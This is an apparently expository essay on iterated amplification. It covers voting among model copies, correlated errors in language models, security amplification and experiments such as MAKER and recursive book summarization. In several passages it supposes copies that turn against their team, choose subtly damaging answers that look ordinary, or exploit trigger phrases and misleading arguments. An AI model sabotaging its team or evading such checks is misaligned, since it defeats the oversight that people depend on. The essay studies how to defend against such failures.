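Suppose β is 2 and h is 0.2. When the group is evenly divided, each copy chooses A 69 percent of the time. When 90 percent of the group holds B, a copy chooses A only 8 percent of the time. The group therefore moves further towards B and tends to stay with about 94 percent holding B, although every member prefers A. If h is 0.3, the preference is strong enough to bring the group back to A.

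De Marzo and colleagues estimate that Gemini could get stuck in this way on 60 percent of the opinion pairs and ChatGPT on 30 percent. In one test with the open model Gemma 3, they took a group of 50 copies and added 35 more that always held the same opinion. The group switched sides and did not switch back when the researchers removed the 35.

In the experiment, any lasting departure from a group's usual preference counts as misalignment. The pairs include contested political questions, so the percentages do not measure how often groups do harm. The copies also saw only how many others held each view, not their reasons. The experiment does suggest that, as a precaution in amplification, a clerk who consults fifty helpers should collect all their answers before any helper sees the others'.

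### What the induction needs

Some formal results show that checking each member separately cannot guarantee that the system is safe. *Safety is Non-Compositional* (Spera, 2026) gives a simple proof with three abilities, where anyone who has the first two gains the third. If the third is forbidden, a helper with only one of the first two is safe, but a pair that has both between them is not. For instance, one helper may know where customers live and another may know when they will be on vacation. Together they can tell a burglar which houses will be empty.

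*Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (Franco and Gershenson, 2026) also shows that agents that are provably safe alone can be unsafe together. It proves that no general method can predict whether an agent with access to a computer will run a program equivalent to a given dangerous one. With limits on memory and time, such a method exists but can take impractically long. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* adds that a group may not be corrigible even if all its members are.

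None of this refutes Christiano, because he needs only one way of organizing a team that works at every round, not a guarantee that every possible team of safe members is safe. Dai described this as a search for some unknown property X such that amplification preserves alignment and X together, even though it does not preserve alignment alone. Christiano agreed that developers could strengthen the induction this way or change how amplification works.

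In more exact terms, the induction needs some property Q that satisfies three conditions:

- H has Q.
- If a learner has Q, then H working with copies of that learner has Q.
- Anything that has Q is benign.

If copying is perfect, each new learner then has Q as well. To qualify as Q, a property would have to include good habits of teamwork. A member with Q would keep trying to help on every message it might receive, state the purpose of each subtask, refuse to manipulate other members, and take responsibility for problems outside its own assignment. Being benign does not qualify, because the second condition can fail, as the example of the clerk who asked two honest questions about refunds shows.

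Adding more to Q makes the second condition easier to meet but the first one harder. Many people are benign in the ordinary sense, but nobody has observed how a person behaves as one of a million copies who each work for a day. Developers could at least study this directly with small teams of real people.

The second condition looks weaker because two of those habits conflict with giving each worker a narrow view. A worker who sees very little cannot pass on the full purpose of a task or notice a problem elsewhere, but showing workers more makes them easier to manipulate. Giving small teams of language models clear responsibilities and a written statement of the goal brought them close to the standard of a single model, but one member of each team could still test the finished work. In larger teams, the induction depends on every harmful step looking wrong to some worker who sees only that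 step and its stated purpose. Christiano considered this plausible, but neither the theory nor the experiments have established it.

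## Do small errors grow as the loop repeats?

Even a benign person has an occasional bad day, and a learner that copies the person will have bad moments too. In iterated amplification, each team relies on many such learners. Mistakes can accumulate within a single letter, where one wrong total leads to another. They can also accumulate from one round of the loop to the next, even if every learner copies its team perfectly.

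### From 1 percent to 63 percent

Suppose each copy of the first learner fails at random on 1 percent of questions. A clerk who never makes mistakes asks ten copies one question each, and a single failure among the ten spoils the clerk's reply. The chance of a bad reply is

1 − 0.99¹⁰ = 9.6%

The next learner copies this team exactly, so it fails 9.6 percent of the time. When the clerk consults ten copies of the new learner, the chance of a bad reply is

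1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ = 63%

After a third round, almost every reply is bad. A more reliable first learner only delays this. If it fails once in a billion questions, the failure rate reaches 63 percent by the ninth round. Christiano pointed out in October 2016 that the chance of failure could quickly approach 1 even if it started exponentially small.

The assumption that any failure spoils the result is pessimistic. A clerk adding up ten accounts may notice that one total is absurd, and in a search for the earliest letter in an archive, misreading one letter usually would not change the answer. But Christiano was mainly concerned with a worse kind of failure, in which a copy stops trying to help and works against the others. It could then choose the most damaging answer that still looks ordinary.

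### Three copies and a vote

Large computer calculations have a similar problem, and the standard remedy is to run the calculation three times and take the majority answer. This triples the computation but makes errors much rarer. Christiano proposed something like this for AI, called reliability amplification. It aims to combine several copies of a system that has a small chance ε of being harmful into a system of similar ability with a much smaller chance of being harmful.

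In his version, three copies discuss a question and each proposes an action. Each copy then approves as many of the three proposals as it likes, and the system picks at random among those with the most approvals. If two or three copies are bad, the vote will probably fail, but this happens only about 3ε² of the time. A single bad copy is much more likely, at about 3ε. If the system then chose a proposal at random, it would pick the bad one a third of the time, and its overall failure rate would be about ε, the same as a single copy's. The vote therefore helps only if good copies can recognize one another's proposals as good more often than chance.

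If two good copies always manage this, the vote fails with probability

3ε²(1 − ε) + ε³

which turns a failure rate of 1 percent into 0.03 percent. A clerk who needs ten answers, each decided by such a vote, gets a bad result 0.30 percent of the time. If the next learner copies this team and its copies vote as well, the second round ends with a failure rate of about 0.03 percent. Errors now shrink as the loop repeats.

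Whether small errors grow depends on the size of the team. With ten helpers, the three-copy vote keeps errors from growing if the first learner fails less than about 3.5 percent of the time. With fifty helpers, the limit is about 0.7 percent. A learner that fails 1 percent of the time then produces a team that fails 1.5 percent of the time, and the next team fails 3.2 percent of the time. Five voters would prevent this growth, but would require running more copies.

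### What the vote has to pay for

Christiano thought a scheme like ALBA would need reliability amplification if it used imitation, alone or combined with reward. An imitator copies its team's random failures, and the next team multiplies them, whereas approval training largely averages them out. He thought developers might need reliability amplification even with approval training, since real learners do not maximize their reward perfectly. Developers could also look for a way to amplify ability that never reduces reliability, but he thought this was strictly harder and preferred to solve the two problems separately.

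Voting makes the system less capable, because copies that spend time arguing about proposals have less time to think of good ones. For the loop to make progress, Christiano wanted

Δ′ / log(R′) > Δ / log(R)

where

- Δ′ is the capability that amplification adds,
- R′ is the factor by which amplification multiplies the failure rate,
- Δ is the capability that the vote costs, and
- R is the factor by which the vote divides the failure rate.

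The left side is the capability gained per unit of reliability lost, and the right side is the capability lost per unit of reliability regained. The formula uses logarithms because changes in reliability multiply from step to step.

For example, suppose a team of ten gains 10 points on some scale of capability and fails ten times as often, so Δ′ and R′ are both 10. Suppose also that the copies are imperfect judges, and that when exactly one of three is bad, its proposal wins 10 percent of the time. A vote then lowers a 1 percent failure rate only to 0.32 percent, so R is about 3.1, and it takes two layers of voting to undo the tenfold increase. If each layer lowers capability by 4 points, the round still gains 2 points overall, but if each layer lowers it by 6, the round loses 2 and repeating it makes the system worse.

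Christiano called the condition quite plausible but not certain. It would be easy to meet if a vote always reduced ε to roughly ε², because R would then grow as failures became rarer. But he expected the improvement to be closer to a constant factor, since good copies will sometimes fail to agree or to spot a bad proposal. He also noted that the reliability of the person and of the learning method limits how low the failure rate can go.

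The scheme needs the good copies to agree, which is difficult when a question has many good answers. In Christiano's example, a system chooses at random among 99 good answers and one bad one. If copies with different good answers cannot agree, nothing distinguishes the bad answer from the others, and the failure rate stays at 1 percent. Agreement is harder on long tasks. Three copies may each have a sensible plan for a legal dispute, but once the group takes the first step of one plan, the group depends on the copy that understands that plan. The copies therefore have to develop a shared plan that any of them could continue.

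The copies also need roughly equal abilities. If a bad copy is much smarter than the good ones, it may win the argument without a majority. Even if it can't get its own proposal accepted, it can support whichever of the other two proposals has a flaw too subtle for the good copies to notice.

### When every copy makes the same mistake

The calculation for the three-copy vote assumes that copies fail independently. But copies of one learner have the same weights and training, so they may all fail on the same question.

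Suppose one error in five is shared in this way. The first learner still fails 1 percent of the time, but on 0.2 percent of questions every copy gives the same bad answer. The other failures are independent. A vote removes nearly all the independent failures but none of the shared ones, so it lowers the failure rate only to 0.22 percent. With ten answers, the first round ends with a failure rate of 2.2 percent, higher than the first learner's 1 percent.

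The results in later rounds depend on what happens to the shared errors. If a team always gives the same wrong answer to a question, a perfect imitator of the team will too, and so will every copy of that imitator. The last column of the table assumes this happens. The column before it assumes, more generously, that only one error in five is shared in each new round.

| Round | No vote | Vote, independent errors | Vote, one error in five shared each round | Vote, shared errors passed on |
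|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.6% | 0.30% | 2.2% | 2.2% |
| 2 | 63% | 0.03% | 5.1% | 18% |
| 3 | Over 99.9% | 0.0002% | 14% | 86% |

A majority vote can even increase the failure rate on a particular question. If each copy independently gets it wrong 60 percent of the time, a majority of three gets it wrong 65 percent of the time. One reader of Christiano's proposal raised this objection and asked what would cause failures that didn't depend on the question. Christiano's definition excludes the problem because it treats the system as having a small chance of being harmful and otherwise being benign on every input. Failures caused by particular inputs need a separate remedy.

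In *universality and security amplification*, Christiano illustrated the difference with copies of himself. On one day in a million, he might feel an irresistible urge to watch the world burn. A large group of copies is very unlikely to contain two who feel it on the same day, so the others can outvote the one who does. But if a clever argument could persuade him to sabotage the group, it would persuade every copy who saw it.

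### Inputs that mislead every copy

A copy of a person inherits the inputs that mislead that person, which might include a trick, a threat, or a confusing screen that makes the person press the wrong button. Christiano proposed security amplification to remedy such weaknesses. Copies form a group that is harder to mislead than its members, the next learner copies the group, and the process repeats with that learner's copies to form a still more secure group. He wanted each round to multiply the difficulty of finding a harmful input, because adding a fixed amount each time would take far too many rounds. The method can remove only weaknesses that come from the person, so any that training introduces need a separate solution.

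Christiano proposed doing this through meta-execution, in which no worker sees the whole input. With the numbered messages in his *alba* code, a worker might see only that a letter consists of sentences [1], [2] and [3]. The workers together build an understanding of the letter.

To show how this could help, he imagined an agent that fails badly whenever it sees the phrase "not playing solitaire". A customer who discovered this could put the phrase in a letter and disable every copy at once. In meta-execution, one worker would see the word "not", another "playing" and a third "solitaire", and each would answer questions about its own word. Other workers would express the combined meaning abstractly, such as "[x] has property [y]", where [y] refers to "does not have property [z]" and [z] refers to "is currently doing [w]". The group could then understand the sentence without any worker reading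 the whole phrase.

The protection does not require anyone to know which phrase is dangerous, which matters because an attacker may be smarter than the people who build the system. Christiano also considered a harder case, in which the agent fails if it merely thinks of the phrase. Workers could then vary their wording at random, so an attacker would have to create a situation that leads them to the exact phrase anyway. If the phrase still came up occasionally by chance, a vote could deal with it. He accepted that the scheme would not work for a phrase as common as "one more".

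Misleading arguments are more difficult because somebody eventually has to judge them. Workers could check each step in abstract form by asking whether conclusion [x] follows from premises [a] and [b], and then check whether the whole sequence of steps should persuade anyone. But an argument might remain convincing at every level, and more rounds would not expose it. Christiano was unsure whether an argument that passed every check should count as misleading.

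His later post tries to define when dividing a question makes it safer. Imagine a person who picks questions at random, using a wide range of harmless methods. If the chance of picking question Q is µ(Q), the complexity of Q is

k(Q) = −log µ(Q)

so a question that comes up once in a million picks has a complexity of about 20 bits. Half the time, the person picks a question and then picks one of the subquestions that would arise in answering it. A subquestion that fits many different questions therefore comes up often and counts as simple. "When did this happen?" could arise from a question about the causes of the Great Depression or one about the effects of the Spanish flu. If each question has 16 subquestions, a subquestion will be simpler than the original as long as it leaves out about 5 bits of information about it.

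If the simplest questions are all safe, and workers can break every more complex question into simpler ones, then the workers as a group can handle some inputs that would mislead a single person, because each worker sees only parts of the input. Christiano was sure this definition of complexity was not the right one, but he thought people could test whether simple questions are safe. Ten people each generating a question every 30 seconds would produce about two million in a working year. If they deliberately looked for harmful questions, they might do as well as a random search of 100 million. Christiano felt fairly safe assuming that 100 million random questions would contain no attack on a careful, well-briefed person, but fairly unsafe assuming the same of 10³⁰.

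Narrow views also take away the context workers need to notice harm. Christiano later added a note to his original proposal saying that meta-execution cannot work on its own, although he still found the basic approach plausible. Until someone finds a method that works, a flaw that affects every copy can pass from round to round, as in the last column of the table.

### A million steps without an error

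Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, showed how well voting can work when errors are nearly independent. Their system, MAKER, solved the Towers of Hanoi puzzle with 20 disks. In this puzzle, the player has to move a pile of disks of different sizes from the first of three pegs to the third, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks this takes at least 1,048,575 moves (2²⁰ − 1), and MAKER made every one correctly.

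Each answer came from a separate call to GPT-4.1 mini, a small OpenAI model. The model saw the rules, the previous move and the current position, and returned the next move and the position that would result. For each step, MAKER collected answers until one was three votes ahead of every other. If a single answer is correct with probability p and all the wrong answers are the same, the correct answer gets ahead by k votes first with probability

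1 / (1 + ((1 − p) / p)ᵏ)

Without voting, a model that gets one step in a thousand wrong has less than a one in 10⁴⁵⁰ chance of completing the puzzle. Requiring a three-vote lead reduces the error rate to about one in a billion per step and raises the chance of completing the puzzle to about 99.9 percent. The required lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps. Even if the model got one step in ten wrong, an eight-vote lead would be enough to finish the puzzle 95 percent of the time.

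The task was favorable in several ways. The prompt contained a complete strategy for choosing each move, so the model never had to decide how to divide the problem. Every step had one correct answer, and MAKER could count votes by checking for exact matches. A worker needed only the previous move and the current position. Because the correct moves were known, Meyerson and colleagues could measure the error rate in advance and choose the lead accordingly. They also tested the model twice on 10,000 random steps, and no step it got wrong in one run was also wrong in the other.

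Even here, some answers shared the same error. Step 10,241 took 18 votes to decide. In the two incorrect answers that the paper prints, the model read the list of disks on one peg from the wrong end, so it thought disk 14 was on top instead of disk 2, and it moved disk 13. Both answers give the same illegal move but describe different positions after it, so MAKER counted them as different votes. This split may have helped the correct answer win.

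MAKER also discarded answers that were too long or in the wrong format, because these often came from confused reasoning. Without this filter, the first two votes were both wrong on many more steps than would be expected if errors were independent. Meyerson and colleagues say removing shared errors is an open problem and suggest rewording the prompt for each vote.

In a preliminary experiment, they also let the model decide how to divide a problem and chose among its suggestions by voting. The system solved every multiplication of two five-digit numbers in the test and 95 percent of those with six-digit numbers. Letting the model divide the problem is closer to what an amplified team does, though multiplication still has a single correct answer. Neither experiment trained a new model on the results, so the experiments tested voting within one round but not how errors pass between rounds.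 They also tested ordinary mistakes, not copies that try to sabotage the group.

### How often language models share mistakes

On less uniform tasks, models often make the same mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared more than 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent if they had chosen randomly among the wrong options. On another set, the figures were 42 and 13 percent. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies. If this continues, better learners will make fewer mistakes, but voting will catch a smaller share of those that remain.

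A correlation ρ measures how strongly two models' errors go together, from 0 for independent errors to 1 for identical ones. *Model Capability Dominates* (2026) uses a standard formula for what N correlated votes are worth:

N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

When attempts have a correlation of 0.3, eight of them are worth 2.6 independent votes, and no number of attempts is worth more than about 3.3. Giving each attempt a different strategy for solving mathematics problems did not help in the paper's tests. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), the average correlation among nine models was 0.39, so the panel was worth only 2.18 independent votes. All nine models were wrong on 51 items, whereas fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent.

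Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for how often two judges both accept a false claim. If they wrongly accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, the rate at which both do so is

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

If two judges each miss 1 percent of false claims and their errors have a correlation of 0.2, both miss about 0.21 percent of false claims, roughly twenty times as often as independent judges would. This is close to the result in the example where copies share one error in five. That example therefore assumes a somewhat weaker correlation than the measured values of 0.3 and 0.39, although correlations measured on hard questions may not apply to easier ones.

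Even the correlations between pairs of models can underestimate how often a whole group fails together. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, tested 67 models on mathematics problems, and all of them failed on 5.2 percent. A calculation from the correlations between pairs predicted 2.1 percent. The difference rests on only 17 problems, so its exact size is uncertain. Voting cannot correct these shared failures because none of the models gives the right answer.

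A majority vote often misses a correct answer that at least one model gave. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that at least one of 15 models answered correctly on 98.4 percent of questions. The majority was right on 84.3 percent, and the best single model on 90.5 percent. When models were wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87 percent of the time on average.

These studies compare different models, but a team in iterated amplification consults copies of the same one, so repeated answers from a single model are a closer match. In *Disagreement-Based Cross-Model Routing for Implicit Video Question Answering* (2026), a majority vote among three answers from Google's Gemini scored 77.38 on questions about videos, slightly below the 78.54 for a single ordinary answer. The model tended to misread a scene the same way each time, such as by counting one person twice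 across two shots.

Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, asked models each question eight times and measured how often a model's wrong answers matched. On difficult four-option science questions, two wrong answers from the same model matched 61 to 65 percent of the time, and 74 to 77 percent when the model wrote out its reasoning first. Reasoning also made errors less common. Across all the tests, the share of problems that a model got right in fewer than half its attempts fell from 36.9 to 13.6 percent. The two effects roughly canceled, so voting removed about the same fraction of the remaining errors in mathematics with or without reasoning.

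One explanation for repeated agreement on a wrong answer is that the model has a stable preference for that answer. Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency*, estimated these preferences from some of a model's answers and used them to simulate others. The simulation drew each answer independently, so any agreement came from the preferences alone. For five open models, these preferences accounted for nearly all the agreement on wrong answers. For GPT-4.1, they accounted for 81 to 93 percent on multiple-choice science questions and 59 to 78 percent on competition mathematics.

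In Christiano's terms, a stable preference like this is a security problem, because the question itself causes the failure. More copies would make the group more confident in the wrong answer. Using different models doesn't help much. Gorbett and colleagues tested simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity to judge whether a claim is true. Pairing classifiers from different model families lowered the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8 to 8.9 percent. With another type of classifier, that share rose slightly.

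A team can catch some shared errors without knowing the right answer by asking about a claim and its opposite separately. If every copy agrees that a customer owes more than $400 and also agrees that the customer owes $400 or less, they are all wrong about one of the two. When Gorbett and colleagues applied this check to models' written answers and corrected for a tendency to say yes, it caught between 30 and 78 percent of the false claims that both models accepted. The check misses consistent errors, such as when every copy accepts the false claim and rejects the true one.

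The figures in these studies are evidence against assuming that copies fail independently on hard questions. They do not measure how often copies would turn against their users together, because the wrong answers are ordinary mistakes. Voting could keep errors small over many rounds if people can divide the work into steps as simple as a move in the Towers of Hanoi. It offers much less protection when a copy has to decide how to divide a task or whether a reply is misleading, because there may be no exact answer to match and the other copies may make the same mistake.

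## What happened when the loop was tried?

A few studies have tested parts of the loop that the voting experiments left out. Three of them, from 2018 to 2021, are dated because their models were far weaker than those of 2026. Later studies use strong language models but usually leave out the person whose judgement the scheme was meant to preserve.

### Five puzzles and a program in place of a person

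In 2018, Christiano and colleagues ran amplification and distillation together on five puzzles, with a short program in place of H. In one puzzle, a table shows which of 64 items follows each item, and the learner, X, has to find the item a given number of steps ahead, up to 63. The program could look up single steps, so it could answer questions about two or three steps without help. For 20 steps, it queried X for the item ten steps ahead, then queried X again for the item ten steps after that. Once X had learned to answer questions about two or three steps, the program could use X to answer questions about four to seven. After X learned those, the program could handle eight to 15, and so on up to 63.

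The rounds overlapped. While the program answered questions with X's help, a second model, H′, learned to predict the program's decisions. H′ then replaced the program on many more questions, and X trained on the answers that H′ and X produced together. To keep training steady, Christiano and colleagues used an average of X's recent versions as the helper instead of the latest one.

X never trained on an answer key. The program had to make between 6,000 and 24,000 contributions, depending on the puzzle:

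| Puzzle | What X has to work out | Calls to the program |
|---|---|---|
| Expression evaluation | The value of a variable in a list of 64 definitions that refer to one another | 6,000 |
| Permutation powering | Where up to 63 steps through a table lead | 7,000 |
| Wildcard search | The sum of a function over every input that fits a pattern | 10,000 |
| Union find | The label that belongs to a group of connected points | 20,000 |
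| Shortest path | The distance between two points in a network with 128 one-way links | 24,000 |

Christiano and colleagues also trained X directly on correct answers, which took tens of millions of examples, at least 400 times the number of calls amplification made to the program. Amplification needed somewhat more training steps and about twice as much computing per question. The ratio of examples to calls slightly overstates amplification's advantage, because one call to a program that already knows the right method is more useful than one correct answer. Even so, amplification would save an enormous amount of human work if people had to supply the help.

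Errors passed from level to level. X was always less accurate than the team it copied, and each team was slightly less accurate than X was on questions one level easier, because the team needed several of X's answers to be right. The losses stayed small enough for X to learn the puzzles almost as fast as it did from correct answers. It may have helped that the program returned a question mark to signal failure when the helpers' answers conflicted, so X could learn to copy the question mark instead of a guess.

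Christiano and colleagues wrote that the experiments did not show whether people can break down interesting real tasks. The experiments also provide little evidence about safety, since miscalculating a distance in a network harms nobody and the program had no values for X to preserve. But they show that the loop can stay stable without an outside measure of success, at least when H divides every question correctly.

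### People who saw one step each

Ought (2020) tested only the human part. Owain Evans, one of the researchers, described the work as experiments with people, without machine learning.

An expert read a film review by Roger Ebert and wrote a claim about it that was either very likely true or very likely false. The expert then argued for the claim either way, using short quotes from the review. In the fuller version, the argument also had subclaims, each with its own quotes. A second expert added quotes against each step. Judges saw one step without the rest of the argument and estimated how likely it was to hold. At least four people judged each step, and one failed step was enough to reject the claim.

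| What the argument contained | True claims accepted | False claims accepted | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| The claim alone | 2 of 25 | 0 of 26 | 55% |
| The claim and quotes | 9 of 25 | 2 of 26 | 65% |
| The claim, subclaims and quotes | 10 of 24 | 1 of 25 | 69% |

These figures make the method look better than it should, because Ought chose the rules for combining judgements after seeing the results, and separately for each row. Two other rules lowered the accuracy of the fullest version to 59 and 55 percent, while rejecting every claim would have scored 51 percent. Ought also could not tell whether adding subclaims made a real difference, and the loop works only if dividing a question further does make one.

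Of the three early studies, this one came closest to testing safety, because about half of the arguments were attempts to get a false claim accepted. Under the strict rule in the table, the judges accepted only one false claim, but they also rejected 14 of the 24 true ones. Under a looser rule, they accepted nine false claims.

One false claim was that a film featured high-school activists. In the quotes supporting the claim, the reviewer called them "rich kids" and "slumming brats", which could easily describe teenagers. The rest of the review made clear that they were adults, and one was a college graduate, but no short quote showed this well. The judges saw only the quotes, so they lacked that context. In eight of the nine false claims the judges accepted, they also failed to notice that part of the claim had no evidence.

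Ought hoped that larger trees would help, because each step could then be simpler. The trees it tested averaged only 4.2 steps, so the experiment is weak evidence about the huge trees in Christiano's proposal. It does show that ordinary people disagree widely about even a small step when they can't see what surrounds it.

### Summaries of whole books

In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, Wu, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI (2021) combined human judges with AI helpers on a task people care about, summarizing novels. Christiano was one of the team's two managers. A fixed program cut a novel into passages, and a version of GPT-3 summarized each one. The program then joined the summaries, usually 10 to 13 at a time, and the same model summarized each group. These steps were repeated until one summary covered the whole book.

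The people who trained the model on the upper levels read the summaries from the levels below and did not need to read the book. Wu and colleagues estimated that each training example would have cost more than 50 times as much without these summaries.

The study also lets us directly compare training by imitation with training by reward. Wu and colleagues first trained the model to imitate summaries that people had written. People then compared pairs of the model's summaries, and Wu and colleagues trained the model to produce the kind people preferred, with a penalty for moving too far from the imitation-trained version. Comparing two summaries took about a third as long as writing one.

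To make the comparison fair, the researchers gave both methods similar numbers of human labels on the easiest task, summarizing single passages, and used a model with 6 billion parameters.

| Labels for imitation followed by reward | Labels for imitation alone | Better summaries | Human time for the first, relative to the second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 summaries and 5,000 comparisons | 10,000 summaries | About equal | Two-thirds |
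| 10,000 summaries and 10,000 comparisons | 20,000 summaries | Imitation followed by reward | Two-thirds |

In 2019, William_S had suggested that a model could learn faster from imitation than from reward if the human examples were good, because it would not have to search for good answers. If the examples were poor or hard to reproduce, William_S thought reward could be faster. The results fit this reasonably well. Imitation gave the model a good start, but additional examples helped less and less, and beyond about 10,000 examples, the comparisons were a much better use of people's time.

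Reward training also worked better than imitation on whole books. Wu and colleagues had two people read each of 40 popular books from 2020 and rate the summaries. The largest model, with 175 billion parameters, scored clearly higher after reward training than after imitation alone, although the reward-trained version had also trained on more data. The imitation model's highest-rated summary of Barack Obama's *A Promised Land* introduced a woman called Laura without explaining who she was. The reward-trained model's highest-rated summary covered the health care law and the raid that killed Osama bin Laden.

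This is good evidence for approval training, because the people who gave the final ratings had read the books. If the model had just learned to please judges who saw only summaries, these readers could have noticed. But the study did not test for rare outputs that fool the judges, the failure Wei Dai worried about.

Even the best model's summaries scored far below human summaries on average, and just over 5 percent of them earned 6 out of 7. Whole-book summaries scored lower than the work at any single level, because mistakes at the bottom carried through to the top. In one passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, a man asks for the heroine's hand. The model reported a marriage proposal, though the rest of the chapter makes it clear that he was asking her to dance.

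Training on more levels did not solve this. A model trained only on the opening section of each book, with one level of combining, did about as well as models trained on the whole tree, and the last 175-billion-parameter model to train on the whole tree was noticeably worse than the one before it. More training on the bottom level generally improved the next level up, but Wu and colleagues suspected that part of the difficulty was that each new model wrote different summaries from those the upper levels had learned to combine. In iterated amplification, each improved helper would likewise change the material the next team works with.

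The experiment also stopped before the final distillation, which would have trained a model to summarize a whole book in one step. One reason was that GPT-3 could take in only 2,048 tokens (words or pieces of words) at a time. A model released in late 2025 could take in 128,000, or about 192 pages. Dividing a novel is therefore much less necessary now, and a similar test would need a harder task.

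### Models that train on their own longer reasoning

Later researchers found a less expensive kind of amplification. They let one model think for longer, try a question several times or check its own answers, then trained it on the results. No person coordinated the work, so something else had to determine which results were worth copying.

The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes STaR, an early example from 2022. The model writes out its reasoning for many problems and is then trained on the attempts that reach the right answer. STaR needs an answer key, which iterated amplification was designed to do without. A related method, ReST, filters the model's outputs with a second model trained to predict what people prefer, so it relies on approval instead of an answer key.

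Without a filter, the loop can make a model worse. *Think, Prune, Train, Improve* (2025) reports that when Meta developed Llama 3.1, training the models with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters on the output of the 405-billion-parameter model improved them, but training the largest model on its own unfiltered output made it worse. Without an amplification step, the largest model had nothing better than its own output to learn from and may have reinforced its own mistakes.

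*Recursive Self-Improvement via On-Policy Distillation for Reasoning* (2026) reports much larger gains from repeated self-training. It follows Qwen3-14B, an open model with 14 billion parameters, on four sets of competition mathematics problems:

| Training step | Average accuracy | Average length of an answer, in tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 21.4% | 3,548 |
| 10 | 25.9% | 4,585 |
| 20 | 42.6% | 7,463 |
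| 30 | 66.4% | 15,877 |
| 50 | 65.2% | 20,050 |

Accuracy tripled in 30 steps, but the answers became more than four times as long. Distillation is supposed to make the work faster, but this model learned to write out much more reasoning for each answer, so the gain probably comes from both better and longer reasoning. After step 30, the answers grew by another quarter and accuracy fell slightly, so the paper recommends stopping early. The survey likewise says that repeated self-distillation without new data can help, but only up to a point.

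### Learning from a debate

A group of models is closer to Christiano's amplified team. In *AgentArk* (2026), several models debate a problem, and a strong model then searches the records of those that got it right. It picks one to three lines of reasoning that use different methods and reach the known correct answer, so the selection still depends on an answer key. A single model trains on the selected reasoning and learns several ways to solve the same problem.

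The student in *MAD-OPD* (2026) instead gets feedback on its own unfinished answers. Two teachers read what the student has written so far and respond separately. Each then sees the other's response and confidence, and revises its own response. In tests with zero to three rounds of debate, two rounds worked best.

The team also has to be better than its members, and for debate this is doubtful. *Self-Organizing Agent Teams Learn to Reason Together* (2026) cites research in which debate did not reliably beat a single model that reasoned step by step or took a vote among its own answers. It proposes that models learn a strategy for working together that they can reuse on other problems, instead of following one that researchers designed. This might make amplification stronger. But if a team is no better than one of its members thinking for the same amount of time, distilling the team gains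 nothing over distilling that member.

### A company that says it uses the loop

The most prominent attempt to build products this way comes from Deep Cogito, a San Francisco company founded in 2024 by two former Google employees. In *Cogito v1 Preview* (2025), the company introduced five open models with 3 billion to 70 billion parameters and said it had trained them by iterated distillation and amplification.

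Deep Cogito uses the name more loosely than Christiano did. Its amplification step lets a model use more computation, for example by reasoning at length, checking answers or sampling several responses. Its distillation step trains the model to produce the improved result directly. The announcement does not describe a person working with copies of the model. The company says it uses the method on all kinds of tasks, including those whose answers no program can check, but does not explain how it decides which of those answers are better.

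The models were good for their size. The company reported that its 70-billion-parameter model beat Meta's Llama 3.3 model of the same size, and said a small team had developed all the models in about 75 days. An outside study, *Energy costs of communicating with AI* (2025), tested 14 models with 7 billion to 72 billion parameters on 1,000 questions. According to Cosmos' *Balancing accuracy and emissions*, the 70-billion-parameter Cogito model was the most accurate, at 84.9 percent.

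Neither result isolates the effect of the loop. Deep Cogito started from Llama and Qwen models that other companies had trained, then added its own training and data. Measuring the loop's contribution would require training the same starting model with an ordinary method, using the same data and computing power. Deep Cogito's announcement includes no such comparison.

For the second release, Deep Cogito's *Cogito v2 Preview* (2025) says the aim was for a model to guess where its reasoning would lead without carrying it out. The largest model, with 671 billion parameters, reportedly matched the Chinese company DeepSeek's R1 model with reasoning that was 60 percent shorter. Successful distillation should produce this result, which is the opposite of what happened to Qwen3-14B. But the largest model also received a training signal for the reasoning itself, which may explain the shorter reasoning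 as much as the loop does. The company conceded that the model was weaker than OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude 4 Opus.

Deep Cogito said that training all eight of its models cost less than $3.5 million. That figure covers its own data and experiments, but the makers of the models it started from had already done most of the expensive early training.

Deep Cogito's *Introducing Cogito v2.1* (2025), which describes the third release, no longer mentions iterated distillation and amplification. It credits "process supervision", which means scoring the steps of a model's reasoning as well as its final answer. The *Deep Cogito* page in Design for Online's model directory says the model learned through self-play with reinforcement learning. SiliconANGLE's *Deep Cogito raises $43M to develop self-improving AI models* (2026) reports that the company uses the loop, reinforcement learning and process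 supervision together.

Outsiders cannot tell how much each part contributes. For its *Cogito* entry, the European Open Source AI Index found no training code, no paper and no information about the data behind the finished model. The directory lists scores from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, which are 72.7 percent on a 2025 mathematics competition but only 16.7 percent on a difficult test of working at a computer terminal. Version 2.1 was still the company's newest model in August 2026, and Artificial Analysis' *Cogito v2.1* page has no score for it on the firm's current overall index. The models show that something in Deep Cogito's recipe works well, but they are weak evidence for iterated amplification specifically.

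### How much depends on an answer key?

By late 2026, the strongest AI systems had outperformed human experts on many problems in mathematics and programming. Answers in these fields can often be checked with a proof checker or a set of tests, much as the final score determines who won a game of Go. That alone suggests that reward on checkable tasks produced much of this progress.

Research on open models supports the same conclusion. Ai2, a nonprofit research institute, trained its Tülu 3 models with rewards for answers that a program could verify. This improved mathematics scores more in the 405-billion-parameter model than in the smaller ones, and Ai2 noted that DeepSeek had seen something similar. If the pattern holds, stronger models gain more from this kind of training. *Agentic Large Language Models* also concludes that self-improvement works best when checking takes little effort.

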